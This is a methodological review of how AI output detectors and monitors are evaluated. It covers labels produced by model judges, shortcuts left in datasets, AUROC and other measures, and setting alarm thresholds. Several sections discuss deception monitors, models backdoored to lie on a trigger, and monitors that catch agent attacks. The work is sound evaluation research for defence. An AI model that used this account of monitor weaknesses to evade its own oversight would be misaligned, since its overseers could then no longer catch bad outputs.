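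Length explains much of this. Word overlap penalises long answers, and in *The Illusion of Progress* answers of more than 100 tokens always fell below the threshold, whether or not they were right. EigenScore also rises with length, with a correlation of 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral, so it gets credit for flagging answers that are merely long. Counting tokens beats every other detector in the table under these labels.

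The effect shrinks when the models write short answers. After the researchers added five examples of short answers to the prompt, EigenScore's mean for Llama was 0.76 with word overlap and 0.75 with the judge.

The paper's most quoted figure, a drop of "up to 45.9%", refers to perplexity on Mistral's NQ-Open answers. Its AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.584, which is a 31% drop from the original score. The 45.9% figure comes from dividing by the lower score instead. For Llama, though, three of the six published detectors in the study did slightly or clearly better with the judge's labels.

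### What a model judge gets wrong

Replacing word overlap with a model judge removes some errors and introduces others. Three annotators checked 200 of Mistral's NQ-Open answers for the same study. They agreed with 73.6% of the judge's hallucination labels, compared with 40.1% of those from word overlap. So about one in four of the answers that the judge labelled as hallucinations in this sample was correct.

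That rate probably doesn't apply to ordinary answers, because the researchers chose the sample to show cases where the two methods conflicted. The sample must also have included answers on which the methods agreed, because both found 95.7% of the real errors.

Mistakes by the judge affect detectors in two ways. If they are unrelated to a detector's scores, they pull its AUROC towards 0.5. Let a be the share of answers labelled bad that are really acceptable, and b the share of answers labelled acceptable that are really bad. Then

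measured AUROC − 0.5 = (1 − a − b) × (true AUROC − 0.5)

With a = 0.2 and b = 0.05, a detector with a true AUROC of 0.90 would have a measured AUROC of 0.80. This makes all detectors look worse and narrows the gaps between their scores, but it doesn't change their ranking.

Labeling mistakes that correlate with a detector's scores can change how detectors rank. A prompted monitor built on the same model as the judge may misread the same answers, and the benchmark would then count the shared mistakes as correct. A probe trained on the judge's labels could also learn the judge's biases. Word overlap and EigenScore are related in this way because both vary with length.

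Some apparent errors come from the instructions rather than the judge. *The Illusion of Progress* treats a refusal as a hallucination, although a reply that there isn't enough information contains no false claim. With example answers in the prompt, Llama refused 692 of the 3,610 NQ-Open questions. These refusals make up roughly a quarter of the answers labelled as hallucinations, so a detector could improve its score considerably by recognising refusals. The labels in *OpenHalDet* came from the same judge, so the same questions apply to them.

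### Merging nine safety datasets

Labels for harmful content depend on a policy, and policies differ, whereas factual answers can be compared with a reference answer. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (Mo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that deletes emails without the user's permission. This breaks the rules for agents, but may not count as harmful under a policy written for toxic text or cyberattacks.

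GuardZoo is a collection of 32,460 conversations from nine existing datasets, built to test safety detectors on one policy. The sources range from Aegis 2.0, with 9,219 examples, to R-Judge, with 632 agent records. Some had only "safe" and "unsafe" labels, and others used different names for similar categories. The researchers merged similar categories, such as "violence and physical harm" from one dataset and "violence, aiding and abetting" from another, until they had 19. They then combined categories that often occurred together, such as hate speech and discrimination, which left 15.

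The old labels didn't fit the new categories well, so they were discarded and every conversation was labelled again. Three models from different companies (Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 Mini and Claude 4.5 Haiku) judged each conversation. If all three agreed on whether it was unsafe and on which categories it violated, their answer became the label. This settled 20,133 conversations, and people labelled the other 12,327.

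The three models therefore failed to agree on 38% of the examples, even though they all had the same list of categories. They could disagree about the category alone, and 35% of the unsafe examples violate more than one, so they probably disagreed less often about whether a conversation was unsafe. Mo and colleagues call the benchmark human-annotated, but models supplied the labels for 62% of it. The models' agreement is some evidence that a label is right, but it is weaker evidence where they tend to make the same mistakes. A prompted monitor based on one of the three would also be scored partly against labels that the same model helped to produce.

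A safety detector can score much lower when the test labels follow a different policy from its own. LlamaGuard3-8B, an open detector, got an F1 of 70% for separating safe from unsafe conversations. When it also had to name the categories, its average F1 over the categories was 4%. After the researchers trained it on GuardZoo's labels, that average rose to 69%. The low score before training is weak evidence about whether the detector could recognise the content, because it hadn't been trained on these 15 categories.

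### When the prompt gives the answer away

Models rarely deceive in ordinary tests, so researchers who study deception have to induce it. In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) gave three open models the same scenarios under five prompts. Two prompts asked for a correct answer or just for an answer, and the other three asked for a false one. After each answer, the model reported how likely the answer was to be true and how firmly it could defend that answer. The researchers treated a low reported likelihood of truth as a sign of deception.

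A monitor based on GPT-5-Nano supplied the labels. It read the target model's reasoning and answer, along with the correct answer, and it agreed well with human annotators (an F1 of 0.916). But its instructions were to label a response "not deceptive" when the evidence was insufficient. If a model deceived without revealing it in its reasoning, the monitor could label the response "not deceptive", and a probe that correctly detected the deception would be scored as raising a false alarm.

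Pooling the prompts creates a more serious problem. On ThoughtCrime, a set of ethical dilemmas, the monitor flagged none of Qwen3-32B's answers under the neutral prompt and 89% under the prompt that asked for a plain falsehood. Suppose a detector scores every answer to the second prompt 1 and every answer to the first 0. It can't tell deceptive answers from honest ones under either prompt, so its AUROC within each is 0.5 at best. With 100 answers to each prompt, all 89 deceptive answers score 1, as do 11 of the 111 honest ones, and the other 100 honest answers score 0. The pooled AUROC is 100/111 plus half of 11/111, or 0.95.

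The same trick works less well on DeceptionBench, where scenarios pressure the model to mislead. The flag rates for Qwen were 47% and 98% there, and the useless detector would get 0.82.

On the prompts that did not ask for falsehood, Asad and colleagues report that low belief had an AUROC of 0.884 for Qwen on DeceptionBench and 0.716 for GLM-4.7-Flash. Scores reached 0.99 when all the prompts were pooled, but the researchers warn that differences between the prompts may explain part of this. The flag rates for GPT-OSS-20B suggest that the warning is justified. On ThoughtCrime, a detector given only whether the prompt asked for falsehood would score about 0.99 over the five prompts. The results from prompts that did not ask for falsehood are therefore a better guide than the pooled scores to how well low belief detects deception that no one asked for.

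A monitor's measured performance also depends on how the falsehoods were produced. The same researchers tested models that others had trained to answer yes-or-no questions wrongly whenever the user's message contained an irrelevant trigger. For one version of Qwen2.5-72B, whose trigger was a female name, the model's reported belief in its false answers averaged 0.87. Its reported belief, stated commitment and token probabilities all had AUROCs between 0.45 and 0.56. A monitor tested only on prompted lies would have looked much better. These answers may not be lies in FAR.AI's sense, though, since the training may have changed what the model treats as true.

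### Shortcuts left by construction

"Machine-written" should be the most reliable label, because the researchers know who or what produced each text, but they also process the human-written and machine-written texts differently. In *CrisisFake*, Zhou and Zhan (2026) built a dataset of 12,000 short social-media posts about disasters and then checked it for traces of their own methods.

The researchers started with 3,000 posts written by people. Qwen2.5-7B corrected the spelling and grammar of each post to make a second human version. The researchers then reduced each original post to a card of facts, and a further-trained version of the model wrote a new post from the card. The fourth version is this machine-written post with some emotion added. All four versions have the same subject, so a detector can't succeed by using differences in the events that people and models write about.

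The researchers removed leaked database fields and other faults, but their cleaning left new traces. Deleting user names that the model had invented left "RT", the mark of a retweet, standing alone in 10.8% of the machine-written posts and in none of the human posts. A placeholder for a user name appeared in 43% of the original human posts and 6% of the machine-written ones.

Existing detectors did badly on these posts, with AUROCs from 0.40 to 0.52. Zhou and Zhan trained a linear classifier on the internal vectors of one of these detectors, OSM-Det, and it reached 0.817. But a classifier that used only seven surface features did better on the original human posts and the factual machine-written ones, scoring 0.784 compared with 0.733 for the classifier on internal vectors. The surface features included the bare "RT", hashtags, dashes and the number of words.

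They removed the suspicious features from every post and repeated the training. On the same two groups, the second classifier's score fell to 0.594, a loss of about 60% of its advantage over chance. Some of that lost advantage may have been legitimate, because people in this dataset did use more hashtags than the model, and a detector could fairly rely on that. But the stray "RT" came entirely from the cleaning, and the seven-feature classifier gave it the largest weight.

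The labels also conflict in 7% of the sets, where the corrected human post and the factual machine-written post are word for word the same, but one is labeled "human" and the other "machine". A detector that reads only the text can't get both right.

### A model's own text and text fed to it

White-box detectors need activations as well as correctly labeled text, and researchers often get these activations by running a model on text it didn't write. A language model's activations depend on the sequence of tokens it has processed. If researchers save a model's prompt and answer and run the exact sequence through the same model again, they get the same activations, apart from small rounding differences. If the text or the prompt is different, the activations may not match those the model had when it wrote its answer.

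Suppose the maker of a synthetic benchmark takes the sentence "France's capital is Paris" and replaces "Paris" with "London". A model that reads it may give "London" a probability of 0.0001, so −log p is 9.2, compared with 2.8 for the unlikely token in the birthday example. Models seldom generate tokens to which they assign extremely low probability, so inserted errors are easier to detect from token probabilities than the errors a detector must find in use. A probe may also find them easier to detect, if the activations reflect how unlikely the text is.

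The meaning of the label changes as well. When a model reads a false sentence from a dataset, the label describes the sentence, not a mistake or lie by the model. A probe trained on such sentences could learn to detect when the model recognises a falsehood. One result suggests that the same signal may not appear when the model writes one. Asad and colleagues trained probes on Qwen's activations to detect a signal that a response was deceptive. The probes scored between 0.92 and 0.96, but the researchers found no evidence that the signal was active while the model was generating the response.

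Leaving out the original prompt can change a model's reported belief even when the model wrote the text itself. The same study showed models their earlier answers in a fresh conversation, without the instruction to give a false one, and asked again how likely each answer was to be true. On two of the benchmarks, reported belief usually rose but stayed low, at 0.07 to 0.27. These written reports don't measure how much the activations changed, but a probe's input would have changed too.

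With a closed model, researchers may have to use a surrogate, an open model that reads the text in place of the model that wrote it. Belikova and Rykov note that this replaces the original model's internal signal with the surrogate's, and say papers should report it. A surrogate from the same family doesn't solve the problem. In Zhou and Zhan's tests, detectors that used Qwen models to compute probabilities scored only 0.42, although a version of Qwen had written the posts. The detectors lacked that version's extra training and the card of facts in its prompt.

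### Overlap between training and test data

A trained detector can score well by remembering its training examples, most simply when the test set contains exact copies of them. In Zhou and Zhan's data, the spelling correction left 52% of the human posts unchanged, so the original and "corrected" versions of those posts are identical. With a random split that puts 80% of the posts in the training set, about 41% of the human posts in the test set (0.52 × 0.8) would have an exact copy in the training set.

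Near copies cause the same problem. Posts about one earthquake share place names, hashtags and casualty figures, and a detector could learn those instead of the difference between people and models. Zhou and Zhan avoided this by training their classifier on 23 disasters, choosing its settings on 10 others and testing it on a further nine. In a hallucination benchmark with several answers to each question, a probe could similarly learn which questions the target model gets wrong, and then recognise those questions in the test set.

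But this precaution did nothing about the stray "RT". The researchers had built and cleaned the data for the test disasters in the same way as the data for the disasters used to choose the classifier's settings, so the shortcuts worked equally well in both. The classifier's similar scores, 0.817 on the test disasters and 0.819 on the others, are therefore less reassuring than they would normally be.

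Holding out an entire source is a stricter test than holding out examples from the training sources. Mo and colleagues trained safety detectors on seven of GuardZoo's sources and kept the other two, Toxic Chat and OpenAI's moderation dataset, for testing. Qwen3Guard-8B had an F1 of 91% on new examples from the seven sources and 37% on the two held-out sources. Conflicting policies can't easily explain the gap, because the researchers labelled all nine sources with the same categories.

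F1 fell partly because it depends on precision, which drops when unsafe examples become rarer. The published accuracy and F1 figures together imply that more than half of the first test set was unsafe, but less than a quarter of the second. They also imply that Qwen3Guard-8B caught between 23% and 37% of the unsafe conversations from the new sources, compared with at least 84% from the familiar ones.

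## Which measures are used to rank detectors, and what does each leave out?

Two researchers who run the same detectors on the same labelled outputs can rank the detectors differently if they summarise the results with different measures. Most measures are calculated from four counts: true positives (TP, bad outputs caught), false negatives (FN, bad outputs missed), false positives (FP, false alarms) and true negatives (TN, acceptable outputs passed). *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) gives most of the formulas below that use these counts.

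| Measure | Formula | What it measures | Needs a threshold? | Changes with the share of bad outputs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall (the same as TPR) | TP / (TP + FN) | Share of bad outputs caught | Yes | No |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | Share of alarms that are correct | Yes | Yes |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | Precision and recall combined | Yes | Yes |
| Balanced accuracy | (TPR + 1 − FPR) / 2 | Average success rate on bad and acceptable outputs | Yes | No |
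| Matthews correlation (MCC) | (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)) | Correlation between alarms and labels | Yes | Yes |
| TPR at a fixed FPR | TPR where FPR equals a chosen value | Share caught within a false-alarm budget | One, set by the FPR | No |
| AUROC | P(bad scores higher) + ½ P(tie) | Ranking of bad above acceptable outputs | No | No |
| Partial AUROC | Area under the ROC curve up to a chosen FPR | Detection at low false-alarm rates | No, only a limit | No |
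| Area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) | Area under precision plotted against recall | Precision over all levels of recall | No | Yes |
| Brier score | Mean of (p − y)² | Distance of probabilities from labels | No | Yes |

In the Brier score, p is the detector's probability that an output is bad, and y is 1 for a bad output and 0 for an acceptable one. The "No" entries in the last column are based on the assumption that bad outputs don't become harder to catch when they become rarer.

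### Measures at one threshold

The next table again uses the invented test of a chatbot's 1,000 answers, in which the detector had a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 5%. It shows the detector's scores when 100 of the answers are wrong and when 20 are, including plain accuracy, the share of all answers that the detector judges correctly.

| Measure | 100 wrong answers | 20 wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.94 | 0.95 |
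| Balanced accuracy | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Precision | 0.64 | 0.25 |
| F1 | 0.71 | 0.38 |
| MCC | 0.68 | 0.43 |

The detector is the same in both columns, but its F1 falls by almost half. Accuracy rises slightly, but this doesn't indicate better detection, because a detector that never raised an alarm would have an accuracy of 0.90 in the first column and 0.98 in the second.

The F1 formula leaves out true negatives, so a detector gets no credit for passing acceptable outputs. If half the outputs in a benchmark are bad, a detector that flags everything has a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67. Its balanced accuracy is 0.5, the same as for guessing.

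MCC runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for guessing, so it often looks worse than an AUROC for the same detector. *DetectAnyLLM* (Fu, Guo and Li, 2025) reports an average AUROC of 0.94 and MCC of 0.76 for its detector of machine-written text. The benchmark pairs human texts with machine texts, so if the detector made both kinds of mistake equally often, an MCC of 0.76 would mean that it misjudged about 12% of each group. A teacher using it at the same threshold would then wrongly accuse about one honest student in eight, which is hard to guess from an AUROC of 0.94.

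### Two detectors whose curves cross

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the TPR against the FPR as the threshold moves from strict to lenient. AUROC is the area under this curve. It also equals the share of pairs, each with one bad and one acceptable output, in which the bad output scores higher, with ties counted as half. Suppose three bad outputs score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two acceptable ones score 0.7 and 0.3. The bad output scores higher in four of the six pairs, lower in one and the same in one, so the AUROC is 4.5/6, or 0.75.

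The area under the ROC curve can hide large differences in the part of the curve an operator would use. Suppose each detector's curve, plotted as (false positive rate, true positive rate), consists of two straight lines from (0, 0) to (1, 1), which meet at (0.01, 0.60) for detector A and (0.10, 0.90) for detector B. The area is 0.003 + 0.792 = 0.795 for A and 0.045 + 0.855 = 0.900 for B. B has the larger area, but at a false positive rate of 0.01 its true positive rate is 0.09, compared with 0.60 for A.

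| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.795 | 0.900 |
| TPR at 1% FPR | 60% | 9% |
| TPR at 10% FPR | 64% | 90% |
| Partial AUROC up to 1% FPR | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Partial AUROC up to 10% FPR | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| Area from 0.1% to 10% FPR, log scale | 0.42 | 0.19 |

The partial areas are divided by the width of their range, so the maximum is 1. B has the better AUROC, but an operator who can tolerate only 1% false alarms would catch more than six times as many bad outputs with A. B overtakes A at an FPR of about 7%.

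Partial AUROC doesn't fully solve the problem, because it averages over a range of FPRs and an operator runs a detector at only one. A has the higher partial AUROC up to an FPR of 10%, although B catches far more at 10% itself. The last row uses a measure from *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?* (2026) that puts the FPR on a logarithmic scale, so that the range from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as that from 1% to 10%. The paper uses it for very strong monitors, whose ordinary AUROCs are presumably all close to 1.

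This conflict also occurs with real monitors. Gao built one that predicts from activations whether a model will refuse a request, then tried optimising it for partial AUROC up to 10% FPR. Its full AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at a threshold meant to give a 10% FPR, its TPR rose from 78% to 81% and its FPR fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. Gao had already seen the test results, so this shows only that the two measures can move in opposite directions. A version aimed at a 5% FPR cut the TPR from 72% to 57%.

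### Rare bad outputs and false alarms

Suppose a model writes 100,000 outputs, of which 100 are bad, and a detector has a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 1%. It raises 80 correct alarms and 999 false ones, so its precision is about 7%. If the FPR were 0.1% with the same TPR, there would be about 100 false alarms and a precision of about 44%. In general,

precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

where π is the share of outputs that are bad, also called the base rate.

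Benchmarks usually contain far more bad outputs than this. On a test set where half the outputs are bad, the detector with an FPR of 1% has a precision of 99% and an F1 of 0.88. Its F1 falls to 0.14 when one output in 1,000 is bad. A reader can recalculate precision for any base rate from the TPR and FPR, but not from F1 alone.

*Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) criticizes the use of ROC curves in medicine more harshly. A doctor choosing a treatment needs the probability that a patient is ill given the test result, but the rates on a ROC curve are the probabilities of a result given illness or health. The paper's author knows of no use of the curve that coherently informs a clinical decision. A person reviewing alarms has much the same problem. But the objection goes too far if it implies that the rates are useless, because the formula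 above combines them with the base rate to give the probability the reviewer needs. The curve doesn't include the base rate, which may be very hard to estimate for something like deception in ordinary use.

The precision-recall curve plots precision directly, and Saito and Rehmsmeier prefer it when bad outputs are rare. But the area under it (AUPRC) has no fixed baseline. A detector that guesses at random has an expected AUPRC equal to the share of bad outputs, which is 0.5 on a balanced benchmark, 0.09 with ten acceptable outputs for each bad one, and 0.001 in the example above. An AUPRC of 0.3 is therefore worse than guessing on the balanced benchmark but 300 times the baseline in the example above.

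The Brier score is even easier to misread. If one output in 1,000 is bad, a detector that gives every output a probability of 0.001 has a Brier score of about 0.001, where 0 is perfect. Its probabilities are right on average, but they don't distinguish bad outputs from good ones.

### The case for and against AUROC

AUROC is the usual measure for ranking detectors. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) gives the two common reasons, which are that it needs no threshold and that it handles unequal numbers of correct and hallucinated answers. The first is particularly useful when detectors have different access, because scores such as perplexity, semantic entropy and a probe's output are on different scales. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) note in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* that 0.5 is a natural threshold for a classifier,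 but that there's no obvious equivalent for a model's token probabilities. AUROC doesn't need one because it depends only on the order of the scores, so any rescaling that preserves the order leaves it unchanged. *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves* (2018) gives this property as one reason for AUROC's popularity.

Two papers disagree about whether the base rate affects AUROC. *Area under the ROC Curve has the most consistent evaluation* lists independence from class proportions among AUROC's advantages, while *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score* calls it sensitive to class imbalance. The pairwise formula supports the first paper. If a researcher copied every acceptable output ten times, the share of pairs in which the bad output scores higher would stay the same. However, the AUROC estimate is less reliable when one group is small, and precision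 can fall sharply while AUROC stays the same.

The main argument against AUROC is that it averages over thresholds that nobody would use. In the example above, detector B's lead comes entirely from FPRs above 7%, which would mean around 7,000 false alarms on 100,000 outputs. *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) should replace the ROC AUC* (Chicco and Jurman, 2023) proposes MCC as the standard measure instead. That would tie the score to an actual decision, but the ranking would also depend on how each researcher picked a threshold and on the benchmark's share of bad outputs.

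AUPRC is the other popular replacement. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) disputes the widespread claim that AUPRC is better than AUROC whenever bad cases are rare. It shows that the two measures weight mistakes differently. Suppose a detector ranks ten outputs from most to least suspicious, and the bad ones are second, third and sixth. The AUROC is 0.76. Moving the bad output in second place to first raises it to 0.81, and so does moving the one in sixth place to fifth. AUPRC, computed as the average of the precision at each bad output, rises from 0.56 to 0.72 with the first change but only to 0.59 with the second.

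An operator with a small false-alarm budget probably prefers AUPRC's weighting, because only the top of the ranking will raise an alarm. A researcher who doesn't know how people will use the detector has no reason to value fixing one ranking mistake over another, and McDermott and colleagues think AUROC suits that case. They also found that AUPRC can favour groups in which positive cases are more common. They simulated two groups, with 5% and 1% positive cases, and repeatedly chose whichever small random change to the ranking most improved AUPRC. AUROC fell for the 1% group, whereas choosing changes by AUROC improved both groups. The equivalent for a safety detector would be getting better at detecting common kinds of harm and worse at detecting rare ones.

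Baker, Bosch and colleagues (2024), in *On Fixing the Right Problems in Predictive Analytics*, defend AUROC as a useful measure that is insufficient on its own. That seems about right for detectors. AUROC is a reasonable first comparison across detectors with different scales, and the TPR at a low FPR is closer to what an operator needs. Choosing a threshold that keeps the FPR low on new outputs is a separate problem.

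### Monitors that answer only yes or no

A prompted monitor that answers only "Yes" or "No" has one TPR and one FPR, so its ROC plot is a single point. Statistical software still reports an area under the curve, usually by joining the point to the corners (0, 0) and (1, 1) with straight lines. *ROC and AUC with a Binary Predictor* (Muschelli, 2019) proves that this area equals (TPR + 1 − FPR)/2, which is the balanced accuracy.

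Detectors A and B have curves of exactly this shape, so they could both be yes-or-no monitors. If so, B has no threshold to adjust. The only way to lower its FPR to 1% would be to ignore nine in ten of its alarms at random, which would also cut its TPR from 90% to 9%.

The area under the ROC curve also depends on how the software counts ties, and a yes-or-no monitor produces many of them. In Muschelli's example, a test catches 50 of 85 positive cases and passes 52 of 84 negative ones. Counting each tie as half gives an area of 0.604, while counting ties as nothing gives 0.364. Two commands in Stata, a common statistics program, return these different values for the same data.

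Comparing this kind of area with a probe's AUROC is unfair to the monitor. Suppose a probe's curve passes through A's point, with a TPR of 60% at an FPR of 1%, but bends upwards afterwards and has an AUROC of 0.90. The two detectors perform identically at the monitor's only setting, yet 0.90 against 0.795 makes the activation probe look clearly better. It would be fairer to set the probe's threshold to match the monitor's FPR and compare the TPRs. Alternatively, the researcher could get a graded score from the monitor in one of the ways described earlier.

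In *POLY-GUARD*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) left out AUPRC because several of the commercial services they tested return no score. They also say there's no clear evidence that token probabilities, where available, are well-calibrated estimates of harm. That would be a good reason to avoid the Brier score, but not AUPRC, which, like AUROC, needs only the order of the scores.

### Averages that hide weak categories

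Kang and colleagues tested 19 safety detectors on examples based on the written policies of companies, regulators and professional bodies. On the examples based on Instagram's rules, the mean F1 across detectors was 0.715 for hate speech and 0.273 for identity misrepresentation. An operator worried about impersonation would learn very little from one average over the set's 23 categories.

A detector's average score can also rise while its score on an important category falls. On the same examples, the average F1 of Meta's LlamaGuard detectors rose from 0.294 in the first version to 0.605 in the fourth. Most of the improvement came from areas where the first version was weak, such as misinformation, where F1 rose from 0.045 to 0.692. F1 on hate speech peaked at 0.777 in the third version and fell to 0.734 in the fourth.

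Average recall also depends on how the categories are weighted. If a detector catches 90% of 900 hateful posts and 10% of 100 impersonations, it catches 82% of all the bad posts, but the average of its two category rates is 50%. Both figures are valid, and "average recall" could refer to either if a paper doesn't define it.

An average F1 can also hide the fact that a detector does little better than guessing. In *POLY-GUARD*, the 1-billion-parameter version of LlamaGuard 3 has a higher average F1 (0.485) than the 8-billion-parameter version (0.423), which Kang and colleagues take as evidence that larger detectors aren't always better. But about half the examples are unsafe, so a detector that flagged half of them at random would have an F1 of about 0.5. The published F1 and recall figures imply that the smaller model's precision was between roughly 48% and 51% in all twelve groups of examples,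 which is what guessing would produce. The larger model's alarms were much more informative on some topics, with an implied precision of about 80% for messaging and 98% for cybersecurity, although it was only about 40% for law. Balanced accuracy or MCC would have made the smaller model's problem obvious.

Averaging AUROCs over groups leaves out differences in score levels between the groups. Suppose the bad message in one conversation scores 0.9 and the acceptable one 0.8, while in another conversation the scores are 0.3 and 0.2. The AUROC is 1 within each conversation, but only 0.75 when all four messages are pooled, because the second bad message scores below the first acceptable one. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports the average of within-conversation AUROCs and states that this corresponds to a monitor with a separate threshold for every conversation,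 which few operators could set. Pooling can also mislead, as the deception tests with different prompts showed, so it's worth reporting both.

### Confidence intervals and paired comparisons

A ranking also needs an estimate of how much the scores could vary by chance. Researchers usually estimate this with the bootstrap. They draw a new test set of the same size from the original, allowing repeats, and recompute the score. They do this at least 1,000 times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

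*Does the Ranking Hold?* (Mittal and Mittal, 2026) compares four hallucination detectors on two small models, with 200 questions for each model, and concludes that the ranking inverts from one model to the other. Semantic entropy came last for Llama-3.2-3B, with an AUROC of 0.69, and first for Qwen2.5-3B, with 0.89. A simple comparison of the words in repeated answers came first for Llama and third for Qwen.

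The data are too limited to support this. Llama answered only 12 questions correctly and Qwen only 5. With five correct answers, moving one from the bottom of the suspicion ranking to the top lowers the AUROC by 0.2. The 95% intervals are therefore wide, from 0.50 to 0.86 for semantic entropy on Llama, and Mittal and Mittal say that no detector's lead is statistically clear on either model. The correlation of −0.80 between the two rankings could also be chance. Four detectors can be ranked in only 24 orders, and four of those give a correlation at least that negative, so two unrelated rankings would do so one time in six.

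Overlapping intervals don't prove that two detectors are equally good. When both are tested on the same outputs, an easy or hard test set tends to move their scores in the same direction, and a paired comparison removes much of this shared variation. Suppose one detector catches 70 of 100 bad outputs and another catches 60. If they were tested on different outputs, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about −3 to 23 percentage points. If they were tested on the same outputs, and the first caught everything the second did plus ten more, it would run from about 4 to 16. With the bootstrap, the researcher computes both scores on each resampled test set and records the difference. Where several outputs come from one task, the researcher should resample whole tasks, because those outputs aren't independent.

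Gao used this method to compare two monitors that flag high-stakes messages from users. One used only features of the text, and the other added activations. Their AUROCs were close, at 0.940 and 0.957, but at thresholds meant to keep the FPR below 5%, their TPRs were 38% and 64%. The paired interval for that difference was 15 to 43 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The second monitor's actual FPR was also higher, at 0.7% compared with 0.3%, which may explain a little of the gap. When the FPR limit was 10%, the difference in TPR shrank to 8 points, with an interval from −2 to 22.

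Some rankings of detectors reverse between datasets by more than small samples can explain. Asad and colleagues scored the same Qwen responses for deception in several ways, including the model's stated belief in its answer and P(True). On the ThoughtCrime dilemmas, P(True) had the higher AUROC, at 0.988 (interval 0.972 to 0.999) compared with 0.951 (0.930 to 0.969) for stated belief. On DeceptionBench, stated belief was higher, at 0.905 (0.881 to 0.928) compared with 0.807 (0.773 to 0.841). The intervals don't overlap on either dataset, and testing more ThoughtCrime examples would only have made a researcher more confident in a ranking that doesn't hold on DeceptionBench. These figures pool prompts that asked for falsehoods with prompts that didn't, so the AUROCs are probably too high, and the pooling may also have affected the order.

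## When can a detector's score support an alarm at a fixed false-alarm rate?

When a paper reports a "TPR at 5% FPR", the threshold usually comes from the test set. The researcher scores every test output, uses the labels to find the threshold that flags 5% of the acceptable ones, and reports the share of bad outputs above it. An operator has to choose the threshold before the outputs arrive, using a calibration set of labelled examples kept apart from the training and test data. A threshold that gives a 5% FPR on the calibration set may give 2% or 20% on new outputs.

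If an operator copies the researcher's method on a calibration set with 100 acceptable outputs, the threshold will be the lowest one that flags only five of them. The true FPR will then be above 5% with a probability of 62%, even if new outputs come from the same distribution, because a sample of 100 often happens to contain few high-scoring outputs. In *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, Tong, Feng and Li (2016) simulated 1,000 datasets of 1,000 examples each, about half of them acceptable, and set a 5% threshold on each in this way. The true FPR was above 5% for about half of the datasets. Splitting the data into five parts and averaging the rates, a common precaution, did not help.

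### What counts as one false alarm

An FPR also depends on what the operator counts. Suppose a monitor has an FPR of 5% per message, and an agent sends ten messages during a harmless task. If the false alarms are independent, the probability of at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.05)¹⁰ = 0.401

so the monitor interrupts 40.1% of harmless tasks. With 20 messages it interrupts 64.2%. To keep the rate per task at 5% with ten messages, the operator would need an FPR of about 0.5% per message.

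False alarms within a task are rarely independent, because a suspicious-looking message often comes from a task with many similar messages. The false-alarm rate per task could be as low as 5% if the same tasks trigger every alarm, or as high as 50% if no task triggers more than one. An operator can't determine where the rate will fall in this range from the rate per message alone, however many messages the test contains.

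The alarm unit is the item for which one false alarm is counted, such as a message, a task or a whole session. It should match what the operator has to act on after an alarm. If a person reviews the whole task after any alarm, the unit is the task, and its score is the highest score among its messages. The operator can then set a threshold on these task scores without assuming anything about how the messages within a task are related.

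Some researchers use different units for detection and false alarms. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, counts an attack as caught if at least one message in the agent's whole run scores above the threshold, but counts false alarms per harmless message. It does this because catching the run is what matters, while monitoring costs more as more messages are flagged. This is sensible for planning, but a monitor that flags messages at random no longer has equal detection and false-alarm rates. If it flagged 5% of messages, it would catch about 40% of ten-message attacks.

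### How many acceptable examples a threshold needs

An operator who wants more than an even chance of staying within budget needs a stricter threshold than the simple method gives. The strictest one the calibration data can supply is the highest score of any acceptable example. Suppose that there are m independent examples and the budget is α. The true FPR at this threshold exceeds α only if none of the m examples came from the highest-scoring share α of the distribution, which has a probability of (1 − α)^m. If the operator accepts a probability δ of going over budget, then

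(1 − α)^m ≤ δ, so m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

For a 5% budget and 95% confidence, α and δ are 0.05 and the formula gives 58.4, so the operator needs 59 acceptable examples. At the same confidence, the operator needs 29 for a 10% budget, 299 for a 1% budget and 2,995 for a 0.1% budget. Tong and colleagues print 45 for the 10% budget, which is the number for a 5% budget at 90% confidence. The examples must be independent alarm units. If the unit is a task, ten attempts at one task count as one example.

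With more data, the operator can use a lower threshold. If the true FPR at some threshold were above 5%, a calibration set of 100 should contain several acceptable tasks that score above it. If only one does, the threshold is probably strict enough. The order-statistic bound turns this into a number. With the threshold at the r-th highest calibration score, and an alarm only for scores strictly above it,

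P(true FPR > α) ≤ Σ C(m, j) α^j (1 − α)^(m−j), summed from j = 0 to r − 1

where C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j examples from m. The right-hand side is the probability that at most r − 1 of the m examples fall in the highest-scoring share α. The operator uses the largest r for which it is no more than δ. With 100 examples and a 5% budget, r = 2 gives 0.037 and r = 3 gives 0.118, so the threshold is the second-highest score. Only one calibration task lies above it, compared with five under the simple method.

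This certainty lowers the detection rate somewhat. On average, the true FPR at the r-th highest score is r/(m + 1), or about 2% in this example, so the operator typically uses less than half of the allowed 5%. A larger calibration set brings the true FPR closer to 5%.

If even the highest score fails the test, the operator should not set a threshold and should use the monitor for something other than automatic alarms. With 23 acceptable examples, the lowest false-alarm rate an operator could certify at 95% confidence is 12.2%. A monitor that never raises an alarm has a false-alarm rate of zero, but that isn't evidence that it works.

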